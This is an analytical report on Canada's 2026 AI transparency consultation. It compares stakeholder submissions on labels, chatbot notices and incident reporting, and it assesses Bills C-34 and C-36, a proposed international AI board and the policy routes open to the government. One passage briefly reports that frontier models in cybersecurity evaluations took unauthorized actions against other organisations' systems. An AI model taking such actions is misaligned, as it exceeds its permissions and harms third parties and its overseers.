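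The CBA's test is better for visible labels, but it depends on context, which can change after publication. Suppose an artist posts an obviously satirical AI image of Parliament Hill under water, and a stranger reposts it as news. The image would have no label, because the artist had no reason to add one and the stranger wouldn't want to. OpenMedia would address this by requiring both visible and invisible watermarks, along with provenance metadata. The invisible watermark could stay with the image when the context changed, and a platform could use it to add a label later.

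OpenMedia, a digital rights group, also wants standard icons and categories to make labels more accurate. It has reached much the same conclusion as an association of lawyers, that one label cannot describe every use of AI. If the government adopted their idea, somebody would have to choose a small number of categories and test whether people understood them, because five kinds of label might be more accurate than one but leave most viewers less informed.

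For content made without AI, OpenMedia recommends promoting records of origin, such as those in the C2PA standard, and supporting local journalism. A newspaper could attach a record showing where a photograph came from and how editors changed it. Honest publishers have a strong incentive to do this. But people might start to distrust pictures without a record, including real ones taken by a witness with an old phone.

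The CBA and OpenMedia both want disclosure for chatbots and other AI systems that deal with people to focus on serious matters. The CBA lists medical, financial, legal and employment contexts as well as public services, and asks for extra protection for minors and vulnerable users. OpenMedia would limit consumer notices to consequential decisions, uses of consumers' data, and points where consumers can turn to a human or appeal. Like ISED, it wants to avoid "disclosure fatigue".

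Limiting notices to serious conversations may save companies too little to be worth the trouble. A chatbot may give a shop's opening hours and then quote a price, so the company would have to work out when the conversation became serious. A single notice at the start would be simpler.

### Whether disclosure is enough

OpenMedia doubts that disclosure helps much when people have no alternative. If every bank in a town uses similar software to assess loans, an applicant who learns this cannot avoid the software by changing banks. The group argues that a few companies already dominate telecommunications and digital services in Canada, and that AI is developing in the same way. It therefore wants people to have the right to give or refuse consent, contest an AI system's decision, and appeal to a human.

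Bill C-36 would let a rejected borrower ask for reasons and respond to them, but it would not let the borrower refuse an automated assessment from the start. A general right to refuse would be expensive for small lenders, and it could not sensibly apply to fraud checks, since fraudsters would use it to avoid them. Even with human review, an employee with 200 cases to clear may simply approve whatever the software recommends. A right of appeal limited to significant decisions, with a duty to give reasons, would avoid most of the cost.

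OpenMedia drew on a 2025 survey of its community. Its *Canada’s Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest* reported that respondents worried more about AI's risks than they valued its benefits, and that most wanted proactive rules. On 5 November 2025, the group sent Solomon and other officials recommendations based on the survey, including stricter oversight for riskier uses, legal safeguards before companies release new models, and a new, broader public consultation. The group repeated its calls for stricter oversight and legal safeguards in September 2026, and it welcomed ISED's latest consultation as a chance to hear from more people.

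The survey is good evidence of what OpenMedia's supporters want, but OpenMedia went too far in presenting the findings as the views of "Canadians". People who follow a digital rights group are probably more worried about technology companies than the average Canadian. The survey also came before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the national strategy and the June bills, so it cannot show what respondents thought of them.

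### How the positions compare

The three respondents also differ on how the government should act, who should have the duties, who should see the results and how far to follow other countries.

| Issue | Geist | CBA | OpenMedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute or standards | A statute limited to disclosure | Rules, standards, guidance and procurement together | Binding rules in advance, with some outright bans |
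| Who has the duties | Mostly AI developers and chatbot operators | For agents, deployers and platforms | Developers for design; deployers for human appeals |
| Public or confidential | Public policies and annual reports | Incident reports coordinated with existing regimes | Systems that can be audited, and an independent regulator |
| Foreign rules | Do not revive an EU-style law | Use interoperable international standards | Use EU-style risk tiers and add personal control |

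#### Statute or standards

Geist warned MPs that pressure to "do something" about AI could produce a bad law. He said Bill C-27 had been a rushed response to such pressure, and he opposed reviving it under a new name. His proposed act would specify what companies must publish without regulating how they build AI. OpenMedia wants the government to go much further, with precautionary, risk-based rules and a ban on clearly harmful and manipulative AI behaviour.

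In its submission on the national strategy, the Law Commission of Ontario (2025) proposed that Parliament first pass a law on the federal government's own AI systems, then use it as the model for private companies. The law would cover decisions on matters such as benefits and liberty, where people usually cannot choose another provider. Starting with government would also delay rules on ChatGPT.

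Experience with AIDA counts more against OpenMedia's plan than against Geist's. Risk tiers require someone to decide which uses belong in each, and the last government took 17 months after introducing the bill to propose a list. A disclosure statute could avoid most of that work, but it would rely on journalists, researchers and officials to read what companies published and respond to it, and companies might still not change anything.

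The CBA's mix of measures would be the easiest to start, because the government can issue guidance, fund research and change its purchasing terms without a vote in Parliament. But purchasing terms apply only to companies that sell to the government, and guidance is voluntary. Several of the CBA's requests, including defined record-keeping periods and clearer liability rules, would need binding rules to be reliable. The association is therefore closer to Geist than its preference for a "proportionate" approach suggests. Like OpenMedia, it wants the government to teach people more about AI, and it wants those programs to go beyond general awareness.

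OpenMedia also objects to the government's plan for enforcing binding rules. It argues that the commission proposed in Bill C-36 would sit within a ministry whose main interest is promoting AI investment, and it wants the independent Privacy Commissioner to stay in charge of privacy in AI. The objection about the ministry fits AIDA's commissioner better than the new commission, whose members would be more independent of ministers. The argument for keeping the Privacy Commissioner in charge is stronger, because the Privacy Commissioner reports to Parliament and the bill would move private-sector privacy to a commission whose members cabinet appoints.

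#### Developer or deployer duties

Geist's three pillars would apply mainly to companies like OpenAI that train models or run chatbots. A retailer that screened job applicants with AI would have little or nothing to publish under them. The CBA pays more attention to deployers, particularly those that use AI agents. An AI agent booking a holiday might read someone's calendar, emails and passport scan, far more than most people would give a travel agent. The CBA wants rules that divide responsibility between the deployer and the platform and require businesses to exercise due diligence.

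Deployers often cannot meet such duties alone. A small travel company may not know why its AI agent sent a passport scan to the wrong hotel, and may lack the bargaining power to make a large developer explain. The auditable features that OpenMedia wants built into AI systems would help, because the system would already be keeping records when something went wrong. The CBA and OpenMedia proposals depend on each other here. The developer would build in the record-keeping, and the deployer would keep the records and answer for what the agent did.

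Small businesses have asked for lighter treatment. One witness told a House of Commons committee that these businesses mostly use AI for low-risk tasks, such as writing text, creating visuals and replying to customers, and wanted simple rules for those uses. Simple rules seem right for text and visuals that mislead nobody, but replying to customers is not always low-risk, as Quinn's mistaken offer to the Toronto car owner showed.

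#### Public or confidential reporting

Geist wants the public to see companies' policies and annual figures. The CBA is mainly concerned with incidents, which it wants companies to report in a way that fits existing sectoral and privacy rules. If a clinic's AI note-taker sent a patient's file to a stranger, the clinic might already have to tell a privacy regulator and a health authority. A separate AI report would add work and might not add any information. The CBA warns that overlapping or low-value reports could make it harder to notice the incidents that deserve attention.

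Coordination only works where there are existing reporting requirements to coordinate with. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects thousands of women causes no privacy breach, and there is no sector regulator to receive a report about it. The government could follow the CBA's advice for clinics and banks and still need a new reporting duty for cases like this one.

A company can report an incident confidentially to a regulator and still inform the public. After the Hugging Face hack in July 2026, OpenAI told both the public and the European AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. This one example does not prove that the European system works, and the full title ends with "If We're Lucky". Geist's policies and totals contain little that an attacker could use, so companies could publish them at once.

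#### Matching foreign rules or going further

Geist told MPs that the EU's approach had failed to find broad support around the world and that even France had slowly backed away from it. OpenMedia prefers the EU's approach to the American one, which it called laissez-faire. They are partly talking about different parts of the EU's law. The duties on high-risk systems are closest to the risk tiers OpenMedia wants, and the EU has postponed them, but its rules on labels and chatbot notices took effect on schedule. Geist's criticism is stronger against the postponed duties than against the labels and notices, and Canada could adopt the notices without the rest of the law.

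The CBA's interoperable standards would save work for companies that sell in several countries. A Canadian developer, for example, could use the same watermark at home and in Europe. But the standards would not settle questions on which other governments have different priorities. Canadians would not learn from an international watermarking standard how often the RCMP asks for their chatbot conversations.

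American disclosure laws may also be vulnerable in court. Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged AB 2013 under the First Amendment's free speech protections. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, by supporters of the law who filed a brief in the case, describes this as the first challenge to transparency laws as applied to the AI industry. Eighteen other organisations signed the brief. The brief's supporters fear that a win for xAI would give companies a way to challenge the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois too.

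A ruling for xAI would not bind Canadian courts. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms also protects expression but allows reasonable limits on it, and in 2007 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld mandatory health warnings on cigarette packages. The federal government might be able to keep a training-data disclosure rule even if American courts had struck down a similar one. Developers would then have to prepare the disclosure for Canada alone, and some might decide that the Canadian market was not worth the work.

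## After 23 September 2026: what the government has said comes next

As of 6 December 2026, ISED did not appear to have published a summary of the responses, a timetable, a draft bill or a decision on AI transparency. Ministers' reported remarks since the consultation closed were about the two June bills, the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) and a proposed international board for AI safety, though ministers may have said more in Parliament or in budget documents that the news did not cover. ISED's only specific promise is still the What We Heard report, for which it gave no date.

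This silence doesn't yet mean much. Only 74 days had passed since the closing date, and the department took longer than that to summarize its previous AI consultation.

### How long the summary might take

The consultation on the national AI strategy ran from 1 to 31 October 2025. ISED published its summary 94 days after the close, and the government launched AI for All 216 days after the close. Khan reported that ISED took 393 days to publish a summary of its consultation on copyright and generative AI. Counted from 23 September 2026, these intervals end between late December 2026 and late October 2027, which is a rough guide to when results of the transparency consultation might appear.

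| Interval | Earlier consultation | Days | Same interval after 23 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing date to summary | AI strategy | 94 | 26 December 2026 |
| Closing date to policy | AI strategy | 216 | 27 April 2027 |
| Closing date to summary | Copyright and generative AI | 393 | 21 October 2027 |

These dates are illustrative, and the April date is an especially weak guide. In October 2025 the government had already decided to write a strategy and wanted ideas for it. This time it has not committed to producing anything after the summary, so there may be no new policy in April or later.

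ISED could finish the summary quickly if it again uses language models to sort the responses. According to Geist, the department said AI had shortened this work last time. But Khan reported that industry stakeholders were sharply divided in the copyright consultation, and the new one reopened part of that dispute by asking about training data.

MPs expect to start amending Bill C-34 early in 2027, so they could read ISED's summary first if it were published in late December 2026. By October 2027, they would probably have finished with the bill.

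### What ministers have said

Solomon sounded fairly committed when he launched the consultation in July. "Canadians need to know when they are interacting with AI systems," he said in the Government of Canada's news release. He also spoke of giving people a voice in shaping transparency measures, which suggests he expected some to follow. ISED was more cautious in the discussion paper, asking whether Canada needed to do anything further. In both documents, the government promised that the answers would inform its next steps, but it could keep that promise by reading the submissions and deciding to do nothing.

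The government has made firmer commitments on related measures. Bills C-34 and C-36 are before Parliament, CAISI is getting more money, and the government has said it will develop a certification program for trustworthy AI. ISED also wrote in the discussion paper that the government would work with frontier AI companies and other countries to protect critical systems from cyber threats. These commitments all came before the consultation, so they do not show how ministers will respond to it.

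On 16 September, a week before the closing date, Solomon told the ALL IN conference in Montreal that Canada was setting up "a regulator with teeth". According to BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* (2026), he meant the Digital Safety Commission, which would enforce both bills. He said it could hold large technology companies to account "with billions of dollars in fines". A penalty of 3% of global revenue exceeds $1 billion only if a company's revenue is above about $33 billion, but the largest technology companies earn several times that.

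The size of the penalties does not help where the bills create no duty, though, as with watermarks from AI image generators.

On the day the consultation closed, reporters asked Solomon whether Canada was taking a leading role on AI safety. He pointed to domestic legislation, including the proposed rules for chatbots, and to a $150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI, according to paNOW's *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). The article does not mention the consultation.

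Solomon gave his fullest answer in Vancouver on 10 November, when a reporter asked whether Canada should slow its adoption of AI and whether it had enough safeguards. He said plenty of AI was already tested and regulated, and gave the example of medical devices, which need approval before sale. But he called the behaviour of the most advanced models "a real concern", because a model may do something its developers did not intend. He then listed the government's responses: the pending legislation, the new regulator, CAISI, a partnership with the United Kingdom and the proposed international board (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*).

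Solomon's remarks on CAISI came closest to the consultation's subject. He said the institute looks at model testing, evaluation and release, and at incident reporting. ISED had also asked about incidents, so this could be a sign of where the government is heading. But CAISI is a research body, which could study incident reporting without receiving any reports, and Solomon did not say companies would have to report anything to it.

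He also repeated that his privacy bill, C-36, would help people take down deepfakes and stop surveillance pricing, although the bill names neither. He apparently did not mention labels on AI-generated content or notices from chatbots, the transparency measures most people would notice.

On 3 December, Solomon told reporters at a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa that the international board needed to be set up very quickly. He gave AI safety and cybersecurity as the reason (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). That urgency may eventually lead to disclosure rules for the most powerful models, but it gives little indication of what the government will do for a job applicant or a bank customer.

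Timing helps to explain the change of emphasis, because ISED wrote its discussion paper before much of that autumn's alarm over advanced AI. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that, by September, cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had resulted in models taking unauthorized actions against other organisations' systems. A minister asked about AI safety after that would naturally talk about rogue models before watermarks.

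### The proposed Technology Stability Board

In mid-September, Carney said that a global "technology stability" board similar to the Financial Stability Board would make sense. Solomon discussed it with other G20 countries on 18 September and with his G7 counterparts on 22 September, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Solomon's December remarks imply that the board still did not exist.

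The G20 created the Financial Stability Board after the 2008 financial crisis to monitor risks that could spread across borders. Carney chaired it from 2011 to 2018. The board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to share information and agree on standards. It relies on its members to carry out what they have agreed, because it cannot fine a bank or force a country to change its laws, and it reviews whether they do.

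In September Solomon said that the new board would evaluate AI models before release, which suggests an organisation with its own testers and access to unreleased models. In November he called it a "cooperative mechanism" through which countries would work together on testing, evaluation, incident reporting and model release. That arrangement is closer to the Financial Stability Board and would leave the testing to national bodies such as CAISI, which could divide the work and compare results.

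The cooperative version would be easier to set up but would depend more on national law. Suppose a Canadian hospital's AI system failed because of a flaw in an American model. The board could warn other countries only if someone had first reported the failure to the Canadian government, and neither June bill would generally require that. Canada could also share CAISI's test results, but CAISI needs either the developer's permission or a legal right of access to test a model before its release.

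A board could still be very useful for sharing information about incidents. California already collects incident reports from AI developers, and New York will start on 1 January 2027, but Canada has no guaranteed access to them. An agreement among governments could provide that access if the states' confidentiality rules allowed it. Canadian officials would then learn of a dangerous failure in California without waiting for the developer or the press to disclose it.

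The board's tasks overlap with two of the consultation's five areas, information about AI systems and serious incidents. Solomon has not said whether the board would publish its findings. If it shared them only among governments, it would still meet ISED's broad definition of transparency, but the public would not see them. The board would not address unlabelled videos or chatbots that pass as human, and Solomon has not linked it to the records that AI agents should keep.

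Membership may be the hardest problem. In June 2025 Solomon argued against strict Canadian rules because the United States and China did not want to accept constraints. A board without the United States would have trouble getting early access to most of the leading models, and one without China would miss many of the best models that anyone can download. If both countries are still as unwilling as he said, his argument against Canada acting alone also applies to his own proposal. But the dangers have become much more visible since then, and he may reasonably think both governments are now easier to persuade.

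In late November the head of the United Nations made a similar proposal, calling for a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Canada's plan and the UN's could support each other, or governments could spend a year disagreeing about which organisation should do the work.

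### Bill C-34 in committee

Bill C-34 has moved fairly quickly. The House of Commons debated it over three days in October and sent it to the heritage committee. The committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings starting in the week of 16 November, according to *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026). That is about eight meetings of the usual two hours, compared with 34 meetings for Bill C-27.

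Marc Miller, the minister responsible, said repeatedly in testimony around the beginning of December that he was "open to amendments". MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) remarked that ministers always say this and rarely mean it. It reported on 5 December that one day of public testimony remained and that the committee would turn to amendments in the new year.

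Most of the debate over C-34 has been about children, not AI. The bill would bar people under 16 from having accounts on a social media service unless the Commission exempted it. To be exempted, the service would need a digital safety plan that satisfied the Commission. Critics say that this would force many adults to prove their age, and that the ban could begin before anyone was in place to grant exemptions. During the October debate, a Conservative MP cited a government estimate that it would take 12 to 18 months or more to appoint the Commission and have it issue rules or guidance.

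The dispute affects transparency in two ways. A platform that wanted its younger users back would have a strong reason to submit a detailed safety plan early, and C-34 requires it to publish a version of that plan. But the delay would hold up labels on synthetic content, since the Commission has to define which content needs them. Geist criticizes the government for leaving dozens of important issues to regulations. One Liberal MP replied that settling them all in the bill would take 1,500 pages, which Geist calls implausible. Including the criteria for labels would add only a page or two to the bill.

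Emily Laidlaw, a University of Calgary law professor, told the committee that the bill should expressly require safety plans to cover addictive design, recommendation systems, content moderation and interactive safeguards. A video app would then have to explain, for example, how it handles the risk of its algorithm repeatedly showing self-harm videos to a depressed teenager. As the bill stands, the company might focus on parental controls and say much less about the algorithm. Miller did not say whether he would accept the change.

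Other amendments could take up the committee's time without affecting AI. The Conservatives want a narrower definition of hate speech, and Miller has shown interest in covering large gaming platforms such as Roblox. The age ban could also be challenged in court. MediaPolicy.ca considers it vulnerable under the Charter's protection of free expression and notes that a similar ban faced difficulties in France. A Canadian court could strike down the ban and leave the labelling and chatbot rules in force, but platforms would then lose one of their reasons to file good safety plans.

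### Bill C-36 and the Liberal majority

C-36 has made much less progress. Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026), the bill's official record, showed no second-reading debate by late July, when MPs were on summer break. The justice minister's Charter Statement, which assesses the bill's effects on constitutional rights, followed on 19 August. The law firm Gowling WLG expected the government to consult businesses and other groups before the House returned on 21 September. Two days before MPs came back, Rijo (2026) wrote in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* that the fall session would decide the bill's fate. By early December, there was no sign that the House had begun to debate it.

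The opposition is probably not the main cause of the delay, because the Liberals have a majority in the House and have shown they can move a bill through it quickly. On 18 June 2026, Bill C-22, which makes it easier for police to find out who is behind an online account, went through committee study, report stage and third reading in a single day. The committee had 30 minutes to go through the clauses, according to Parliament Audit's *In a Single Day, the Lawful Access Bill Cleared Committee, Report Stage* (2026). Global News reported in *Liberals dismiss ‘tinfoil hat’ privacy fears as lawful access bill passes* that opposition parties had wanted to address privacy concerns, but the government shut down debate.

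C-34 creates the regulator that C-36 would expand, so it makes sense for the government to pass C-34 first. But MPs can debate one bill while a committee studies the other. If C-36 is still waiting in the spring, it will most likely be because the government preferred to use the House's time for other business.

The government's majority makes both bills much more likely to pass than C-27 was. The government can win votes in committee as well as in the House, and the next election is not due until October 2029. It cannot rush them through the Senate in the same way, because most senators do not belong to a party caucus. Prorogation could still kill either bill, as it did C-27, although a majority government has less need to prorogue.

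Because the Liberals have a majority, people who want stronger transparency rules have to persuade ministers. A Conservative or Bloc Québécois MP could propose an amendment requiring every chatbot to identify itself as AI, but it would pass only if the Liberals supported it. In a minority Parliament, the opposition parties could have combined to pass it. If Miller or Solomon supported such a notice, they could have it in a bill within weeks.

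### Choosing a route

The government does not have to pass a law. The main options differ in whom they would bind and how soon the government could start.

| Route | Who would have to comply | What the government needs to do | What it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend C-34 | Large social media platforms and some chatbots | Win votes on a bill already in committee | Chatbot notices and content labels |
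| Amend C-36 | Businesses that handle personal information | Start second-reading debate, then amend | Automated decisions |
| Pass a separate act | Anyone Parliament names, within its powers | Approve, draft and pass a new bill | All five areas |
| Standards and certification | Companies that choose to take part | Fund the work and agree on tests | System information and agent records |
| Revise the Voluntary Code | Companies that sign | Negotiate the text | Practices that are still changing |
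| Change procurement terms | Companies that sell to the government | Rewrite federal contracts | System information and incidents |

Amending C-34 would be the quickest way to get a binding rule. The bill now requires only that regulated chatbots have measures against deception. The heritage committee could require them to tell users they are AI, which would fit easily within the bill's scope. It could perhaps also make a regulated chatbot such as ChatGPT mark the images it generates so platforms could recognize them. In his submission to the consultation, Geist argued that C-34's labelling duty does not fully deal with misleading synthetic content. Marking images when they are generated would fill part of that gap.

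This route has two obstacles. C-34 probably excludes standalone image generators and Quinn, the car dealership's chatbot. The committee's chair could refuse an amendment extending the bill to either, because the House has already approved the bill's principle and scope. The other obstacle is timing. Miller is responsible for C-34 and Solomon for the consultation, so the two ministers and their departments would have to agree on the wording soon, possibly before ISED had published its summary.

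C-36 offers more time, as ISED could finish its summary of the consultation before MPs amend the bill. Solomon is responsible for both the bill and the consultation. The obvious improvement would be to require banks to tell rejected borrowers, in the refusal itself, that software had played a part. If Solomon wanted larger changes, he could send C-36 to committee before second reading, when MPs have more freedom to amend it. But C-36 is a privacy bill, so rules on AI-generated songs or medical software failures would not belong in it.

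A separate act could cover all of this, including Quinn, but it would be slower. C-34 took a little over five months to get from introduction to its first committee hearings. At that pace, a transparency bill introduced in June 2027 would reach committee that November. Before it could be introduced, Solomon would need cabinet's approval and the drafters would need time to write it. The bill would also compete for debating time with C-36, which has been waiting since June.

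The government could shorten this considerably by keeping the act small. A bill that required only watermarks, chatbot notices and reports of serious incidents would give MPs less to argue about than AIDA did, and the Digital Safety Commission could enforce it. The government's majority would then make passage likely. It is unclear whether cabinet wants such a bill, and ministers have said little since September to suggest it is a priority.

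Standards and certification don't need a vote in Parliament, and the government has already promised money for the Standards Council of Canada's AI program. They suit problems that nobody yet knows how to solve by law. Engineers could agree on what an AI agent's log should contain, or on a common test of how often a chatbot invents facts, and a hospital could then ask for a certified product. But a company whose product would do badly on the test can choose not to seek certification. The standards would be more valuable if Parliament or a regulator later made parts of them compulsory.

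A revised Voluntary Code might attract more signatures than the first. In early September the government released a voluntary framework for building data centres responsibly, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, according to BetaKit. OpenAI had not signed the AI code at its launch in 2023. But companies that want to build data centres in Canada have an obvious reason to please the government, so these signatures are weak evidence that more companies would sign a new AI code. A new code could add incident reports and records for AI agents, but companies would still decide whether to follow it.

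Procurement has more force than a code because contracts bind the companies that sign them. A federal contract for an AI assistant could require the supplier to warn the government within days of learning about a serious security flaw. If such a clause had covered Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025, federal departments using it could have restricted its access to sensitive files months before the public learned of the flaw. Other customers would have benefited only if Microsoft or the government had warned them too. Large suppliers might find it simpler to offer every customer the same terms, but they would not have to.

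The best plan is probably to use the fast routes where they fit, without expecting too much of them. The government could start on a chatbot notice in C-34 and better purchasing terms in early 2027, and both would cost it little. But the Toronto car owner would not have learned from either measure that Quinn was a machine. That would have required a general rule on chatbots, either through a new federal act or through a consumer protection law in Ontario.
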